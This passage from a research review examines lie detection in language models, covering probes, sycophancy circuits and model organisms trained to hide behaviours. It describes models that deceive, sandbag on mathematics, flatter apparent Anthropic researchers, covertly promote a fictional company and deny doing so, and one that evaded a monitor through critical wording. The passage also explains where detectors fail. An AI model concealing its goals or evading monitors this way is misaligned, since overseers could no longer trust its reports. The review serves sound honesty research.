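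Smith and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or may have acquired a habit of writing critically about some applicants. The summaries would look the same either way, but Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow.

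Mistakes in the questions can also cause honest answers to be labelled as lies. In the multiple-choice dataset of Liars' Bench, a model is counted as lying if it gives the listed answer under neutral wording and a different one under a harmful framing. Cooney and colleagues asked another model whether it agreed with the listed answers. It disagreed in 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. If a question has two defensible answers, a model could switch between them without lying, and the benchmark would still record a lie. Faulty questions would then be more common among the supposed lies, as they seem to be here.

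If 34% of the labelled lies were sincere, and a perfect detector scored them like any other honest answer, its AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.83. The true share is unknown, because the checking model can be wrong and a faulty question does not guarantee a sincere answer. The knowledge reports draw on the same pool of hazardous questions, so some of their labels may also be wrong.

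Asking a model directly does not reliably distinguish a lie from ignorance. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama-3.3-70B about four hidden behaviours it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations. It confessed to them in 17.5–20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. An experimenter who treated these confessions as evidence of what Llama believes would misclassify its honest denials as lies.

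### Models whose beliefs have some support

Cooney and colleagues tried to build better test cases by training 13 model organisms, covering seven hidden behaviours, from two Qwen reasoning models. One type underperforms on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages. Another praises a user's work uncritically if the user seems to be a researcher at Anthropic. When a user asks about the hidden behaviour, each organism acknowledges it in its reasoning and then denies it in its answer.

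The researchers kept only denials where this reasoning showed the belief. But the training examples had included such reasoning, so the organisms could have been imitating it without holding the belief. The researchers therefore also tested them on unfamiliar tasks where the belief was relevant but not mentioned, such as the French translation described earlier. The newer Qwen organisms with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 78% of these tasks. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar problems. A response learned only for a few phrases would be unlikely to transfer this well.

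Three lie detectors that do not use the written reasoning did much worse on these organisms than on models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
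| Probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

AUROC fell less for the two probes, so part of their problem was the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary replies. The probes still scored many lies higher than honest answers, but not high enough to cross that threshold.

The drop has at least two causes. The researchers compared organisms trained to hide a belief about the user's gender with a model that was only prompted to hide it. The probe read after "did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, so the training seems to have made these lies harder to detect. The other two detectors were near chance even on the prompted model, apparently because they had learned something specific to the lies in their training data.

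A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the organisms, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies whose reasoning revealed the belief. Any test that depends on verifying beliefs has a similar bias, because verifying a belief is itself a form of lie detection. Its scores therefore apply only to lies that some method can already expose.

### A truth probe that also detects obedience

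A probe can also measure the wrong thing when every label is correct. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, showed this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report the value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. If the secret value is 1, the two possible labels for a trial are:

| Label | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|
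| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the game requires | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an experimenter trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The true value and the required answer are then the same in every example, so a probe for the truth and a probe for the required answer are the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, and the probe's scores must satisfy

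$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{required}} = 1$$

A truth probe with a score near 0 is therefore also an excellent detector of what the game requires the model to say.

Jayabahu used rewards to train a Gemma model until it lied to rivals in every test. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for truth in conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the truth. The first probe scored low because it had tracked the required answer. Its score alone therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

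The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may be reading a copy the network kept. Still, the model must have used that value, because it varied between trials and the model always gave rivals the opposite one. D is therefore −1, which means the backward reading came from a model whose output depended completely on the truth.

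Probes do not always give backward scores. In two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the secret value, probes fitted only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Testing a probe on additional honest conversations would not show whether it is a truth probe. For one prompt, two probes were both perfect with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 with rivals. To identify a truth probe, experimenters need examples where the truthful answer differs from the one the task requires.

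### The same denial, true and false

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, roughly half containing a statement that contradicted something established earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. The text could supply most of the training labels, which avoided some of the uncertainty about what a particular model believed. The researchers tested the probes on the seven types of organism from Cooney and colleagues, plus one of their own.

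Their main probe reads several layers and every token of the last exchange. On five of the eight organisms, it separated false denials of the organism's own goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997. In a closer comparison with the earlier work, its median AUROC on the seven shared organisms was 0.94, while the best earlier probe reached 0.75. Much of the earlier failure was therefore due to the detectors, and the models' activations contained more information about these lies than the earlier probes had picked up.

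The organism that underperforms at mathematics was the exception, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal when it had no mathematics problem to solve. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. They may be right, but the example also put evidence of the behaviour into the text, and the probe had learned to use that kind of evidence. Their explanation also risks circular reasoning, because the label can no longer test the probe if the probe's failure counts as evidence that the model lacked the belief. The researchers therefore used a separate model trained to describe activations, which also performed worst on this organism.

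Their own model organism is the best test that uses identical words. When the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model answers questions about computer hardware by steering the user towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denies doing so. When the prompt describes a free user, it behaves like the original model. The weights, the question and the denial can all be the same while only one line of the prompt changes.

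For enterprise customers, the probe flagged 94% of the denials of the Bird Labs goal but only 2% of the honest denials of other goals. For free users, at the same threshold, it flagged 2% of the denials of the Bird Labs goal. The probe therefore responded when the model had the goal and denied it, and not to the enterprise line or a question about Bird Labs alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model acts as a different persona for free users, one that does not believe it has the goal.

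The score also controls for the topic. After the denial, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured the difference between the probe's readings for the answers "Yes" and "No". A probe that detected only the topic of Bird Labs would give similar readings for both. The result looks more like a falsity signal than the knowledge direction does.

However, the signal appears in the follow-up exchange, after the model has finished the denial. The model's tendency to answer "No" rather than "Yes" to the follow-up question detected these lies almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.99, so the model could apparently recognise the denial as false when asked about it. Testing whether it did so while writing the denial, and whether that affected what it wrote, would require an intervention before the denial begins.

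## Why one honesty mechanism would be surprising, and the case for expecting one

A probe that flags false denials about several hidden goals suggests that those denials have something in common inside the network. But two behaviours can have "the same mechanism" in at least five senses, and evidence for one sense may be only weak evidence for another.

| Sense | What the two behaviours share | What would support it |
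|---|---|---|
| Cause in training | The same data or reward produced both | Changing that data or reward changes both |
| Character trait | Both express one disposition, such as carelessness about truth | Training on one makes the other more common |
| Components | The same attention heads or MLP blocks take part in both | Ablating them stops both |
| Direction | The activations shift the same way in both | Steering along one vector changes both |
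| Causal connections | The output depends on the same internal variables in the same way | Changing the stored answer has the same effect on both |

Two behaviours can share a component but not a direction, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a network has two attention heads, and each adds a pair of numbers to the residual stream. If the first head adds (3, 0) when the model lies and (0, 3) when it agrees with a user's mistake, the two behaviours share a component, but their directions are unrelated. Ablating the head stops both behaviours, while subtracting (3, 0) stops only the lie. Now suppose instead that the first head adds (3, 0) when the model lies and the second head adds (3, 0) when it agrees with the mistake. Subtracting (3, 0) stops both behaviours, but ablating the first head stops only the lie.

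Lying and agreeing with the user could share a head and a direction but still differ in their causal connections. Suppose head (3, 0) keeps the stored answer out of the reply in both cases. If the lying model then picks some other city while the agreeing model copies the user's answer, the flip test still distinguishes them, because D is below zero for the lying model and zero for the agreeing one.

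The hypothesis that a single honesty mechanism makes a model's statements follow its stored answers is about causal connections, so the other four kinds of evidence support it only indirectly.

### Different inputs

Guessing, lying and talking with indifference to the truth require different information. Signals for familiar names in Gemma and Claude suggest that whether a model guesses or declines to answer depends on how well recall has worked. To lie, a model needs a stored answer and a rule for departing from it. Indifferent talk requires only that something other than the truth, such as the user's opinion, determine the reply.

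A component that measured only the strength of recall could not distinguish an honest "Canberra" from a lying "Sydney", because the model may recall Australia's capital equally strongly in both cases. A component that compared the reply with the stored answer would have nothing to compare it with if the model had never learned the capital. A single honesty mechanism would therefore need both the strength of recall and the comparison. It could combine them in one rule, "give the stored answer if there is one, and otherwise admit that there is none". But a network could also learn the two halves of that rule separately, and many chat models seem to have learned to give stored answers better than they have learned to admit having none.

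### Different pressures in training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why next-word prediction leads to false answers even if the training text contains no errors. They compare writing a valid sentence with judging whether a given sentence is valid. Any base model can act as the judge if we accept the sentences to which it gives a probability above a threshold and reject the others. Its errors as a judge set a minimum for its errors as a writer:

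$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own sentences that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of sentences it misjudges when shown an even mix of valid sentences and random errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false sentences, and $\delta$ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is tiny because each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong dates. A well-calibrated model that misjudges 10% of sentences about birthdays will get nearly 20% wrong when it writes its own.

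Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. Kalai and colleagues show that, for facts like this, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once in training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than an admission. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$, stating it in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer.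 If $t$ is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses one point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1).

None of this requires a model to contradict anything it has stored. The usual explanation for sycophancy is a different pressure, human raters' preference for replies that agree with them. Recent evidence complicates that explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how strongly the training data of three open model families pointed along a direction for sycophancy. The human preference data scored higher than the supervised training examples in only one family, OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that preference training can also pass on the sycophancy of the model that supplied the training examples. A model may therefore learn to agree with users even if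 no rater rewarded agreement at that stage.

Separate pressures are good evidence of separate causes in training, but weaker evidence of separate mechanisms. A reward for confident answers could teach a model both to guess when it has nothing stored and to ignore what it has stored. Conversely, two unrelated rewards could change the same few attention heads.

Indifference raises a more basic difficulty. If nothing connects what a model has stored about Australia to its reply, indifference has no active component to share with lying. This argument counts against a single mechanism of dishonesty, but it leaves open a single mechanism of honesty, since the same mechanism might connect stored knowledge to the reply whenever a model answers honestly.

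### How one truth direction could arise

One reason to expect a common mechanism is the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements in training text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*). For example, a page where someone calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to include the claim that the Earth is flat. A network that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the rest of the page better.

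Their evidence from real text is limited. In 2,913 news articles, 2.1% of the events that annotators gave a definite label were marked certainly false, and two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as false. The figures therefore show that denials cluster, which is not quite the same as false statements clustering.

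The toy model gives a clearer picture of how a truth direction could develop. It is a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP blocks. Each training example has four tokens, such as "Australia, Canberra, France, Paris". With probability $\rho$, both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that can tell from the first pair which kind of example it has will predict the last token better. When there are many possible answers, the saving in bits is

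$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is 1 bit if half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The network detects a false pair by cancellation. In simplified form, "Australia" adds a vector $c$ for its capital and subtracts a vector $s$ for itself. A capital adds the vector for its country and subtracts its own:

$$\text{Australia, Canberra:}\quad (c_{\text{Canberra}} - s_{\text{Australia}}) + (s_{\text{Australia}} - c_{\text{Canberra}}) = 0$$

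$$\text{Australia, Paris:}\quad (c_{\text{Canberra}} - s_{\text{Australia}}) + (s_{\text{France}} - c_{\text{Paris}}) \neq 0$$

The network then applies normalisation, a standard step that rescales its activations to a fixed length. After a true pair, little is left over, so rescaling strengthens the next prediction and the network confidently completes "France" with "Paris". After a false pair, the remainder takes up much of the fixed length, so the prediction is weaker. Rescaling also separates true from false contexts along a direction that a linear probe can find.

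This developed in two phases. In a version with 512 subjects and 99% true examples, the network memorised the answers within about 1,000 batches of training, and it still gave correct answers after a false pair. A linear probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches. Around then, the network also became less confident after false pairs. Small transformers trained on ordinary factual sentences went through the same phases.

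Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, which was trained on real text. The correct ending to a factual statement was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering the model along the direction from false to true tended to make the correct ending more likely again, which suggests that the direction affects what the model writes.

These experiments are better evidence for a shared falsity signal than for a shared honesty mechanism. The small transformers learned one kind of fact at a time, so the results do not show that one direction would cover capitals, languages and birthdays. The network also uses the signal to match the preceding text, so detecting a falsehood there makes it less likely to state the next fact correctly. This helps prediction, but an honesty mechanism would do the opposite. Post-training would have to connect the signal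 to the output in a new way, and might do so differently for different behaviours.

### Reused parts

Training tends to adapt parts a network already has. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates. They propose that a base model learns to simulate the many characters in its training text, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. As evidence, they cite features that are active on text of people being sycophantic and that make the Assistant sycophantic when researchers boost them.

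If the Assistant's traits come from a common stock of characters, the same components might produce several traits. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found such components in two open models for six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and defeatism. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same three attention heads in layer 14 contributed most to all six. In Qwen2.5-7B, three heads in layer 20 did. The researchers steered hallucination in Qwen through three heads in layer 19 instead, because that layer affected it more. When they ablated Qwen's most influential heads while prompting it for a trait, the trait weakened sharply and general knowledge was unaffected.

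This resembles the first arrangement in the small example, since each trait has its own vector but the traits share many heads. This overlap is poor evidence for an honesty mechanism, because the heads that sycophancy shares with humour probably control style. To link lying and sycophancy through honesty, an experimenter would have to find heads that matter for both but not for humour.

### Traits of character

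A single trait could also underlie behaviours that have different immediate causes. A person who is careless about truth may guess, flatter and exaggerate on different occasions, and training that made a model more like such a person could increase all three.

Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2025) on "persona vectors", which are directions for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Researchers find each vector by contrasting system prompts that ask for the trait with prompts that discourage it. Adding the vector produces the trait, and both prompts and training data can strengthen or weaken it.

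"Hallucination" has a narrower meaning in these experiments than in everyday use. One of the prompts that Izawa and colleagues list instructs the model to make up a plausible answer rather than admit uncertainty. The vector therefore represents a policy for what to do when the model doesn't know the answer. A trait could link that policy to sycophancy, but it could not explain why the model didn't know the answer.

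Some evidence suggests that training on errors affects honesty more widely. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on wrong answers and then tested its honesty under pressure. On one part of the test, the honesty score fell from 56.9 to 34.3 after training on bad mathematics and from 55.1 to 38.0 after training on bad medical answers. Although the training examples were errors, the resulting failures included statements the model had reason to treat as false.

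The trait that spreads from training on false answers may be overconfidence rather than dishonesty. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) examined twenty training sets with different proportions of false answers, using the activations of a model that had not yet trained on them. Within each of four subjects, sets with more errors produced activations further along the directions for dishonesty and overconfidence. Across all twenty sets, the overconfidence reading correlated moderately with how misaligned the trained models became (0.55), while the dishonesty reading barely correlated with it (0.05). These results fit a model learning to assert things too firmly at least as well as they fit a model learning to deceive.

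Traits can also change separately. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained models on answers written in the voice of a sycophantic or a hallucinating character. The trait spread from the training subject, such as health, to others, such as car maintenance. In a second experiment, they trained models to show a trait only when the prompt contained a trigger. The trigger sharply raised that trait and left the others low. If sycophancy and hallucination expressed a single disposition, raising one should have raised the other. However, the training data also included ordinary answers to the same questions without the trigger, and this contrast may have kept the change narrow.

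Changing one trait in a model is likely to change others somewhat, even traits unrelated to honesty. *PERSONA* (2026) found that steering a model to be more nervous also made it more careless, with carelessness rising 18% as much as nervousness. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) removed all the overlap between directions for different personality traits and found that steering became much less effective. An effect of sycophancy training on lying could therefore be evidence that the two share something specific to honesty only if it exceeded the effect on unrelated traits.

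Marks and colleagues consider a developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt confidential. The reply "I don't know" would be false, while "I can't say" would keep the secret truthfully. From their account, they predict that only training on the first reply will make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. They also describe an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it broadly misaligned, but not when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. If a dishonest trait explains the effect of training on wrong answers, asking for wrong answers in the training prompts should likewise protect the model's honesty in other settings. If the training instead damages the components that retrieve facts, the wording of the prompts should matter less.

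### Deception by an ignorant character

A network that can simulate many characters can mislead people without any of those characters lying. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that has learned to simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a version of Alice who knows the results and pretends not to. It could also simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, whose denial would be sincere, when the Olympics come up.

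With the second solution, the model could pass every honesty test. Any plain question about the 2024 Games would make it simulate Bob, so neutral questioning would find no stored answer. If the network computes its falsity signal from what the current character knows, the signal would be inactive. Changing the stored results would not affect the denial, because the switch depends on the topic and not on who won. The model would look ignorant, although it could use the stored results when simulating Alice.

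Marks and colleagues offer this as a possibility but do not present a model that does it. The forum post *when role playing do models believe what they say* discusses a model that plays Charles Darwin in 1882 and denies all knowledge of DNA. It raises the related question of whether the role changes the network's internal representation of what is true or only its output. If the representation changes, an honesty mechanism could work perfectly for every character and the model could still deceive through its choice of character. Experimenters would then have to look for the mechanism that switches characters, for instance by ablating a component that responds to the Olympics and checking whether the model then names the winners.

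### One pathway that can fail in several places

The arguments on both sides are compatible with a middle position. Honest speech may depend on one pathway, which retrieves the stored answer, keeps it available and passes it to the reply. Dishonest or mistaken speech may result from a failure at any point along that pathway, so it would have several possible causes even if honesty has a single mechanism.

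This position makes a prediction that neither of the others makes so clearly. Suppose an experimenter inserts "Canberra" into the network just after the retrieval step, in four models that would otherwise answer "Sydney":

| Why the model answers "Sydney" | Where the pathway fails | Answer after the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| It never learned the capital | Retrieval finds nothing | Canberra |
| The user's opinion redirected its search | Retrieval finds "Sydney" | Canberra |
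| The prompt told it to lie | A later step rejects the retrieved answer | Sydney or another wrong city |
| It copies the user whatever it has stored | Retrieval has no effect on the reply | Sydney |

The insertion repairs only the failures that come before it. Sycophancy appears in two rows because a model could agree with a user through a redirected search or plain copying. Some earlier results fit this picture. In Llama, the user's opinion reaches the last token before retrieval begins, whereas a model instructed to lie can still state the correct answer once researchers ablate a few heads.

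The claim that a model has one honesty mechanism risks being true by definition. Any model that can answer questions must have some route from what it has stored to what it writes, and a model that lies uses most of that route too. Calling the route an honesty mechanism is informative only if different kinds of honest answers pass through the same steps, and they may not. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers along two paths at once, and these may not have much in common with the path that retrieves a capital city or a fact about the model itself.

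The three views differ in what an intervention should do:

| View | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One honesty mechanism | An intervention fitted only to lies also makes the model resist users' mistakes and admit when it has no answer | One intervention corrects lies and leaves sycophancy unchanged, while another does the reverse |
| Several mechanisms | Each case needs its own intervention | One narrow intervention corrects all the cases |
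| One pathway, several failures | A repair works only at or after the point of failure | The place of the repair makes no difference, or honest answers on different subjects use separate routes |

An intervention would also have to leave other behaviour unchanged. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that a hallucination vector changed three models' rates of refusing harmful requests more than their rates of hallucination. A model steered with such a vector might say "I don't know" more often because it had become more likely to refuse everything. To rule this out, the experimenter should include questions that the model can answer. An honesty mechanism should make the model admit ignorance about an unrecorded birthday and still name Canberra as the capital of Australia.

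## What lying and sycophancy share inside the model

A 2023 experiment on Llama-2-7b, a small base model, gave an early sign that sycophancy and untruthfulness might have something in common inside a network. It used 5,000 pairs of texts in which an imaginary user asked about a matter of opinion. One text in each pair ended with the answer that suited the user, and the other ended with the opposite answer. The average difference in activations between the two gave a direction for sycophancy. Adding this direction made the model less accurate on TruthfulQA, and subtracting it made the model more accurate, even though the questions in that test contain no opinion to agree with. For example, the model credited the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" to Mozart when the direction was added, but called it a traditional tune when the direction was subtracted.

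TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, so a direction that pushes the model towards what a user wants to hear may also push it towards what many people believe. The direction could also have made the model more assertive, since three of the published wrong answers begin "The answer is, of course". *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that a 2024 follow-up found only a weak effect on TruthfulQA.

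Two more careful comparisons from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Pandey's *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* concludes that models use the same attention heads to judge false statements, to lie and to agree with mistaken users. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues found that probes for truth miss sycophancy almost completely.

### The same attention heads in different tasks

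Pandey compared two sets of prompts for each of four tasks:

| Task | One set of prompts | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A user states a wrong answer and asks whether it is correct | A user states the right answer and asks the same |
| "Factual lying" | The model has to say whether a false statement is true or false | The model has to say whether a true statement is true or false |
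| Instructed lying | The prompt calls the model dishonest and tells it to assert a wrong answer | The prompt calls the model honest and asks for a truthful answer |
| Opinion | Agreement with a contested claim, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza | Disagreement with such claims |

The activations came from the last token of each prompt, before the model had replied. Each attention head $h$ then received a score for each task:

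$$w_h = \left\lVert W_h\,(\bar{v}_h^{+} - \bar{v}_h^{-}) \right\rVert$$

Here $\bar{v}_h^{+}$ and $\bar{v}_h^{-}$ are the head's average outputs on the two sets of prompts, and $W_h$ converts them into what the head adds to the residual stream. The double bars denote the length of the result. A high score for sycophancy means that the head adds something very different to the residual stream when the user is wrong, but it does not show that this difference affects the reply.

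For a model with $N$ heads, Pandey listed the top $\sqrt{N}$ heads for each task, so two random lists would share about one head. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of its top 15 for sycophancy were also in its top 15 for "factual lying". Across twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. Some overlap is normal because some heads are active in many tasks. Even unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment, gave 4 to 7 times the overlap expected by chance.

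The name "factual lying" is misleading because the model doesn't lie in that task. It judges whether a statement is true, which an honest model also has to do. The overlap therefore shows that a network handles "Is this user right?" in much the same way as "Is this statement true?" The finding is real but not very surprising, since both prompts call for a short verdict on a claim.

Instructed lying is closer to the usual meaning of "lying", and its overlap with sycophancy was smaller in most models. The overlap ranged from 25% in Phi-4 to 74% in Qwen3-8B across seven models. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, it was 5.5 and 7.0 times chance, no more than for the unrelated tasks. The two sets of prompts also differ in more than honesty, because only one contains an instruction to lie and a wrong answer. A head could score highly by responding to either the instruction or the wrong answer.

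Heads that appear in two lists could still do different work in each task. To check, Pandey used path patching, which replaces the signal along one connection at a time and measures how the reply changes. Each connection runs from one head to another or from a head to the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections correlated at 0.993 between sycophancy and judging statements. Across all three pairings of sycophancy, judging statements and instructed lying, the correlations were at least 0.973 in Gemma-2-2B and at least 0.988 in Phi-4.

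These correlations are much better evidence of shared computation than the lists, although a few very strong connections can produce a high correlation even if the rest differ. Patching whole heads gave more mixed results. When Pandey ranked heads by their causal effect, sycophancy and judging statements shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B but only 3 of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The opinion task also used many of the same heads, but its direction was nearly unrelated to the one for factual correctness, with a cosine similarity below 0.14 in every model tested. In another Gemma model, Baez and colleagues found that giving way on facts and giving way on opinions had a more unified representation than in a Llama model. The two results are compatible because Baez and colleagues compared giving way with holding firm, while Pandey's sycophancy direction separates wrong claims from right ones,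 and opinions are neither.

### Silencing the shared heads

When Pandey set the output of Gemma-2-2B's 13 shared heads to zero, the model agreed with mistaken users 81% of the time instead of 28%. Its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, going from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference rather than knowledge.

Silencing the shared heads did not ruin the network's accuracy, so some other part of it must also be able to detect whether a statement is false. The heads may hold one of several copies of this information, or they may pass it to the part that determines how the network answers a user. Either way, they seem to help Gemma resist mistaken users, because it resists much less without them.

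Accuracy also held steady in Qwen2.5-32B, which went from 68.5% to 67.5%. In Qwen3-8B, it was 50% before and after the intervention. This shows little about whether the intervention did any damage, because the statements come in pairs, one true and one false, and a model that guessed or called everything true would also score 50%.

The effect on agreement also varied between models. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points, the opposite of what happened in Gemma. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the heads' output with its average changed agreement no more than doing the same to random heads. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, since other routes in a large model may take over. But removing the whole sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement in Llama-3.1-70B by 10.5 points.

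Pandey also ran the reverse test, switching off every attention head and then restoring the shared ones in order of importance. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two heads returned agreement to its normal level. In Phi-4, restoring one head raised it from 1% to 41%. Pandey takes this as evidence that the heads can produce sycophancy by themselves. But attention heads move information between tokens, so a network with nearly all of them off can hardly connect the user's claim to the question. Its "yes" may reflect only a bias towards that word.

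In Gemma, one end of the shared direction makes "neither", "none" and "nothing" more likely, and the other end makes "yes", "yep" and "agreed" more likely, so the heads may carry a general readiness to reject or endorse. In Llama-3.1-8B, Pandey compared the 100 sparse-autoencoder features that changed most in each task. Sycophancy shared 41 of them with judging statements, but it also shared 24 with classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Over half of the overlap between sycophancy and judging statements could therefore come from evaluation in general.

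### What remains after training against sycophancy

Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same base model but different post-training. The older version agreed with mistaken users 39% of the time, and the newer one 3.5%. Sycophancy and judging statements still shared nearly as many attention heads in the newer version (51 of 72) as in the older one (57 of 72). Removing the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 27 points in the newer version and 10.5 in the older one.

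Pandey also trained two models directly against sycophancy. Agreement with mistaken users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on the sycophancy prompts could still separate true from false statements about as well as before, with its AUROC falling from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. As a control, Pandey trained the same models on the same prompts with the preferred replies shuffled, which changed the AUROC by no more than 0.002.

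Pandey's interpretation is that training hides the circuit for sycophancy without removing it. But the circuit may have survived because the training needed these heads. The training rewarded the model for correcting the user in the half of the examples where the user was mistaken, and for agreeing in the half where the user was right. A model can learn this only if it can tell wrong claims from right ones, so whatever it uses to separate them should survive. The larger effect in the newer Llama also fits this explanation. If its post-training taught it to rely more on the signal when resisting users, removing the signal should do more damage.

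The overlap in heads also seems to arise before post-training. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, sycophancy and judging statements already shared 7 of their top 15 heads.

### Truth probes that miss sycophancy

Ying and colleagues began with five types of truth:

| Type | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
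| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | A judgement that an action, such as giving a jury correct information, is right |

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type of truth worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional truths separated true from false empirical statements with an AUROC of 0.99. But probes trained on these types did little better than guessing on two datasets about lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

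In the sycophancy dataset, the model drops its original answer for one preferred by a user who sounds like an expert. Each case has a control with the same question and user biography, but in which the user prefers the model's original answer. Because the model agrees with the user both times, a probe cannot tell the two replies apart by detecting agreement. A probe trained on this dataset still separated them with an AUROC above 0.95. The network therefore represents something different when it gives up its own answer, but a probe for factual truth does not detect it.

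That difference may reflect the model being less sure of an answer it did not originally choose, rather than a falsity signal. The activations come from the tokens of the reply, when the model is already stating the user's answer. Llama-3.3-70B switched answers on only 8.5% of questions, and more often when it had been less confident. Ying and colleagues tried to limit this problem by keeping only confident original answers, or only correct ones, and both filters gave similar results.

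In the other difficult dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user therefore expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies. These are not lies by the usual definition, because the model says what it holds true. A perfect detector of literal truth would get every label backwards and score 0, while a perfect detector of whether the model followed the prompt would score 1. A score near 0.55 could come from a probe that responds to a mixture of the two, so this dataset is weaker evidence against a general truth direction than the sycophancy dataset.

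### How alike two truth directions are

Cosine similarity treats every dimension of the activation space alike. In Llama-3.3-70B the space has 8,192 dimensions, but the data vary mostly along fewer than 100. Two probes can agree on those and still look unrelated because they differ on the thousands of others. Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

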